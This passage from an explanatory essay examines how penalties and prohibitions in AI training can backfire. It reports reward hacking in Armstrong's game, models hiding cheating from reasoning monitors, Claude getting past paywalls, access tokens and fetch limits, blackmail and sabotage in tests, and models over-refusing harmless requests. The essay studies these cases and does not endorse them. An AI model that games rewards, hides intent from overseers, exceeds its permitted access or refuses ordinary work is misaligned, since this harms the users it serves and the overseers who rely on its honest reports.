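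The argument has three preconditions. First, the agent must search for ways to reach its goal, so that blocking one way leads it to another. Second, the world must offer too many options for anyone to check them all. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works just like it. Third, the agent must lack an exact definition of what people value. A chess program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting its definition of winning.

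People behave this way too when they treat the law only as a source of penalties. After a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to a similar one that falls just outside the law's wording. Yudkowsky recommends restricting an AI to kinds of action that people have approved, rather than letting it choose from everything they haven't forbidden. This is residual prohibition again, and it means the AI must pass up good options that nobody has thought to approve.

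A commenter named Paul agrees with much of this but doubts it is a separate problem. He thinks "maximise X, but not by doing Y" is plainly a doomed design, and that sensible developers will avoid building systems that maximise any explicit definition of what is good. Yudkowsky suspects that even a system designed to do what people approve of would end up searching for whatever gets the most approval.

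Paul's objection has some force, because nobody writes out a language model's goals as a formula. But during training, a program or another model scores the language model's behaviour, and developers add penalties to that score. Experiments are needed to find out whether this produces a model that shares the developers' aims or one that avoids only what they penalised.

### Saving people and filling the score bar

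Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Armstrong also built a small game called "Humans" in which a penalty backfires. People enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past some obstacles and off the right-hand side. One key makes the person furthest to the right drill through an obstacle, and the other makes that person explode, which clears some obstacles but kills anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows whenever someone escapes, and a large yellow frowning face appears after an explosion to remind the player that this was a mistake.

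A program learned a reward function from recordings of a person playing a game well. It learned to recognise rescues from the ten frames before and after each one, and did so almost perfectly on new recordings. But rescues and a growing bar always occurred together, and the bar was easier to detect, so the learned reward responded mostly to the bar.

The frowning face covered the bar with a large patch of yellow. The reward function scored this higher than an actual rescue, so an agent trained to maximise the reward blew people up one after another. The designer had added the face as a warning, but the program could not learn its meaning from the recordings of good play.

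Armstrong's agent then looked for its own mistake by comparing the high-reward scenes from its own play with the rewarded scenes in the recordings. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart almost at once, more quickly than it could tell one set of levels from another. The agent therefore relabelled its own high-scoring scenes as negative examples and learned a new reward function. Under the new function, the best policy was to keep pressing the drill key, which saves nearly everyone. This time, the classifier could not easily distinguish the high-scoring scenes from those in the recordings.

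The agent flagged its successes as suspicious because they looked unlike anything in the recordings, without anyone labelling the explosions as bad. Armstrong acknowledges that unfamiliar successes might instead come from a clever and legitimate strategy, so the agent also combined the two reward functions. Maximising the lower of the two scores saved almost everyone. Averaging them made training unstable, and giving the original reward extra weight in the average was disastrous.

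To find out what the reward function had learned from the negative examples, a reader re-ran the experiment with two kinds of artificial scene. In one, the bar grew although nobody had escaped, and in the other, somebody escaped but the bar stayed still. A function that had learned to value rescues should score the first low and the second high.

The negative examples barely changed either response. The response to the bar alone rose from 0.578 to 0.597, and the response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed close to zero. This was true however many negative examples the reader tried, up to the 720 that Armstrong used. The reader concluded that these examples could remove a particular way of cheating but could not supply the concept of saving someone.

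Then the reader altered some pictures of rescues so that the bar did not grow, and labelled them positive. As few as 40 of these pictures raised the response to a rescue with a frozen bar above zero. They also cut the response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191, although the reader had never labelled such a scene negative. Both changes carried over to levels the program had not trained on.

The altered positive examples contained information that the negative ones lacked, so the comparison is not quite between "yes" and "no". In the agent's own play, the bar grew when, and only when, someone was rescued, so the agent's mistakes couldn't separate the two events. A negative example showing the bar growing with nobody saved would have been a near miss and might have worked as well. The reader's explanation is still convincing when corrections come only from what a learner happens to do.

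The game is also very simple, with two keys and one obvious way to cheat. In this game the corrected agent can aim to fill the bar without doing harm, because drilling both fills the bar and saves people. If a later version had a third key that filled the bar directly, the agent would probably press it.

### Hiding a shortcut instead of giving it up

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They also sometimes cheat in training, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

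According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but often in less incriminating words. A developer who looked only at the 61% fall would have thought the penalty was working.

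In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since shortcuts that earn reward tend to become more common anyway. The run was small, and Google did not use it to build any released model.

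Researchers at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intention but still cheated at a significant rate.

In both cases, training penalised a certain kind of reasoning but still rewarded the shortcut. Similarly, if housemates scold a guest for announcing "I'm having some of Ana's yoghurt", the guest might stop announcing it but keep eating the yoghurt. The housemates would then be worse off than if they had said nothing, because they would no longer hear about the mistakes they wanted to correct.

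### Getting around restrictions

People also restrict what AI agents can do during a task, for instance by limiting which web pages they can open. Such a restriction is a prohibition only if the agent interprets it as one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models worked around such limits. Claude reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

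The link shorteners fit Yudkowsky's description, since one route was closed and Claude took another to the same page. But the incidents don't show what Claude had learned about the limit. Claude may have assumed that the limit was a problem with its tool rather than a prohibition, and there is nothing wrong with working around such a problem. This excuse is less plausible for a fee, which exists to keep out people who haven't paid.

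Training may encourage either mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that cybersecurity tests push models to persist and work around obstacles. This habit is useful in an exercise but dangerous when the obstacle protects a real system. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of more serious incidents during such exercises. The models never stopped trying to solve the exercise, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. When the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

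A more controlled test gives a model a task that it cannot complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists how often two models cheated on such tasks, with and without an instruction not to:

| Task | Model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
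| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded better to the instruction, which cut its cheating by almost half on the coding problems and by about 70% on the others. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer-use tasks after the instruction, though this may be due to chance. Even the newer model cheated on one coding problem in five despite a plain prohibition. These tasks are a hard test because the only acceptable outcome is to admit failure. Like the bread and jam in the example of the guest, that outcome is worth nothing, so every forbidden option looks better.

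Better results on a known test also don't show that the underlying problem has gone. Earlier research found that leading models would resort to blackmail in invented scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, new failures should appear after old ones are penalised. But researchers would also find new failures if the models had always been capable of them and nobody had looked.

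### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also learn too broad a prohibition. Suppose that 40 of the requests in its safety training contain the word "kill", and all 40 are dangerous. A model that refuses every request containing the word will handle all 40 correctly. But if only two in every 100 such requests are dangerous in ordinary use, it will refuse 98 harmless requests for every two dangerous ones. More examples of dangerous requests can't correct the mistake, because the model is right to refuse those.

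In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. They wrote 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

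More safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that adding a few hundred examples of safe answers to a model's training data made the model much safer, but adding too many led it to refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models on harmless prompts that seem toxic and on 600 toxic prompts. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts tended to reject more of the harmless ones too.

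That pattern suggests that many models became safer partly by becoming more reluctant in general. A safety score therefore means little without a score on harmless prompts. Developers now commonly measure both. Google's safety tests for Gemini, for example, count both unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The pairs in *XSTest* are useful for the same reason as Winston's near misses. If a dangerous request and a harmless one both contain the word "kill", the word can't be what makes a request dangerous. But the harmless request is a positive example, because the model has to learn to answer it, and a list of prohibitions alone would leave it out.

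Reducing one of these errors doesn't have to increase the other. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, trained models on the text of the company's safety policies and taught them to reason about the relevant parts before answering. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. For example, a model that considers a policy on violence may notice that a question about how to stop a computer program poses none of the dangers the policy is meant to prevent.

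### Teaching reasons and good examples

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards explaining what they want from their models. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept some firm boundaries but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

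Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The principles that Bai and colleagues used in 2022 were mostly a sentence or two each, whereas the new document explains at length what Anthropic hopes Claude will value and why. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. These are safe to treat as absolute because Claude can always obey all of them at once by declining to act. But the constitution also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe choice.

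The constitution also warns that a model trained on a narrow rule might learn more than the rule. Suppose developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might start to behave as if it cared more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, even in conversations on other subjects.

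Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research trained a model on real coding tasks where it learned to cheat, and the bad behaviour spread. The model also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage software, which nobody had trained it to do. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but problems persisted when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat but the bad behaviour did not spread, so the effect of learning to cheat depended on how the training presented cheating.

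This supports giving models explanations, although it does not test whether a *true* moral reason works better than a rule. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They compared a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", with constitutions that target particular faults. The largest models they trained could generalise from the single principle and did not express interest in power, although the principle did not include this. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over specific kinds of harm. A general aim can therefore cover faults that nobody has listed, but the model must already know a good deal about what is best for humanity.

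Anthropic believes Claude's blackmail behaviour in tests originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the model learned from examples of how an AI behaves that nobody had labelled as examples to avoid. Gulf News adds that, according to Anthropic, newer models no longer behave this way.

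In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that training that included the principles behind good behaviour worked better than training on demonstrations alone, and that using both worked best. This is the most direct evidence that reasons help a model beyond the cases it has seen. However, it comes from one developer's models and tests, and the study compares reasons with demonstrations rather than with prohibitions.
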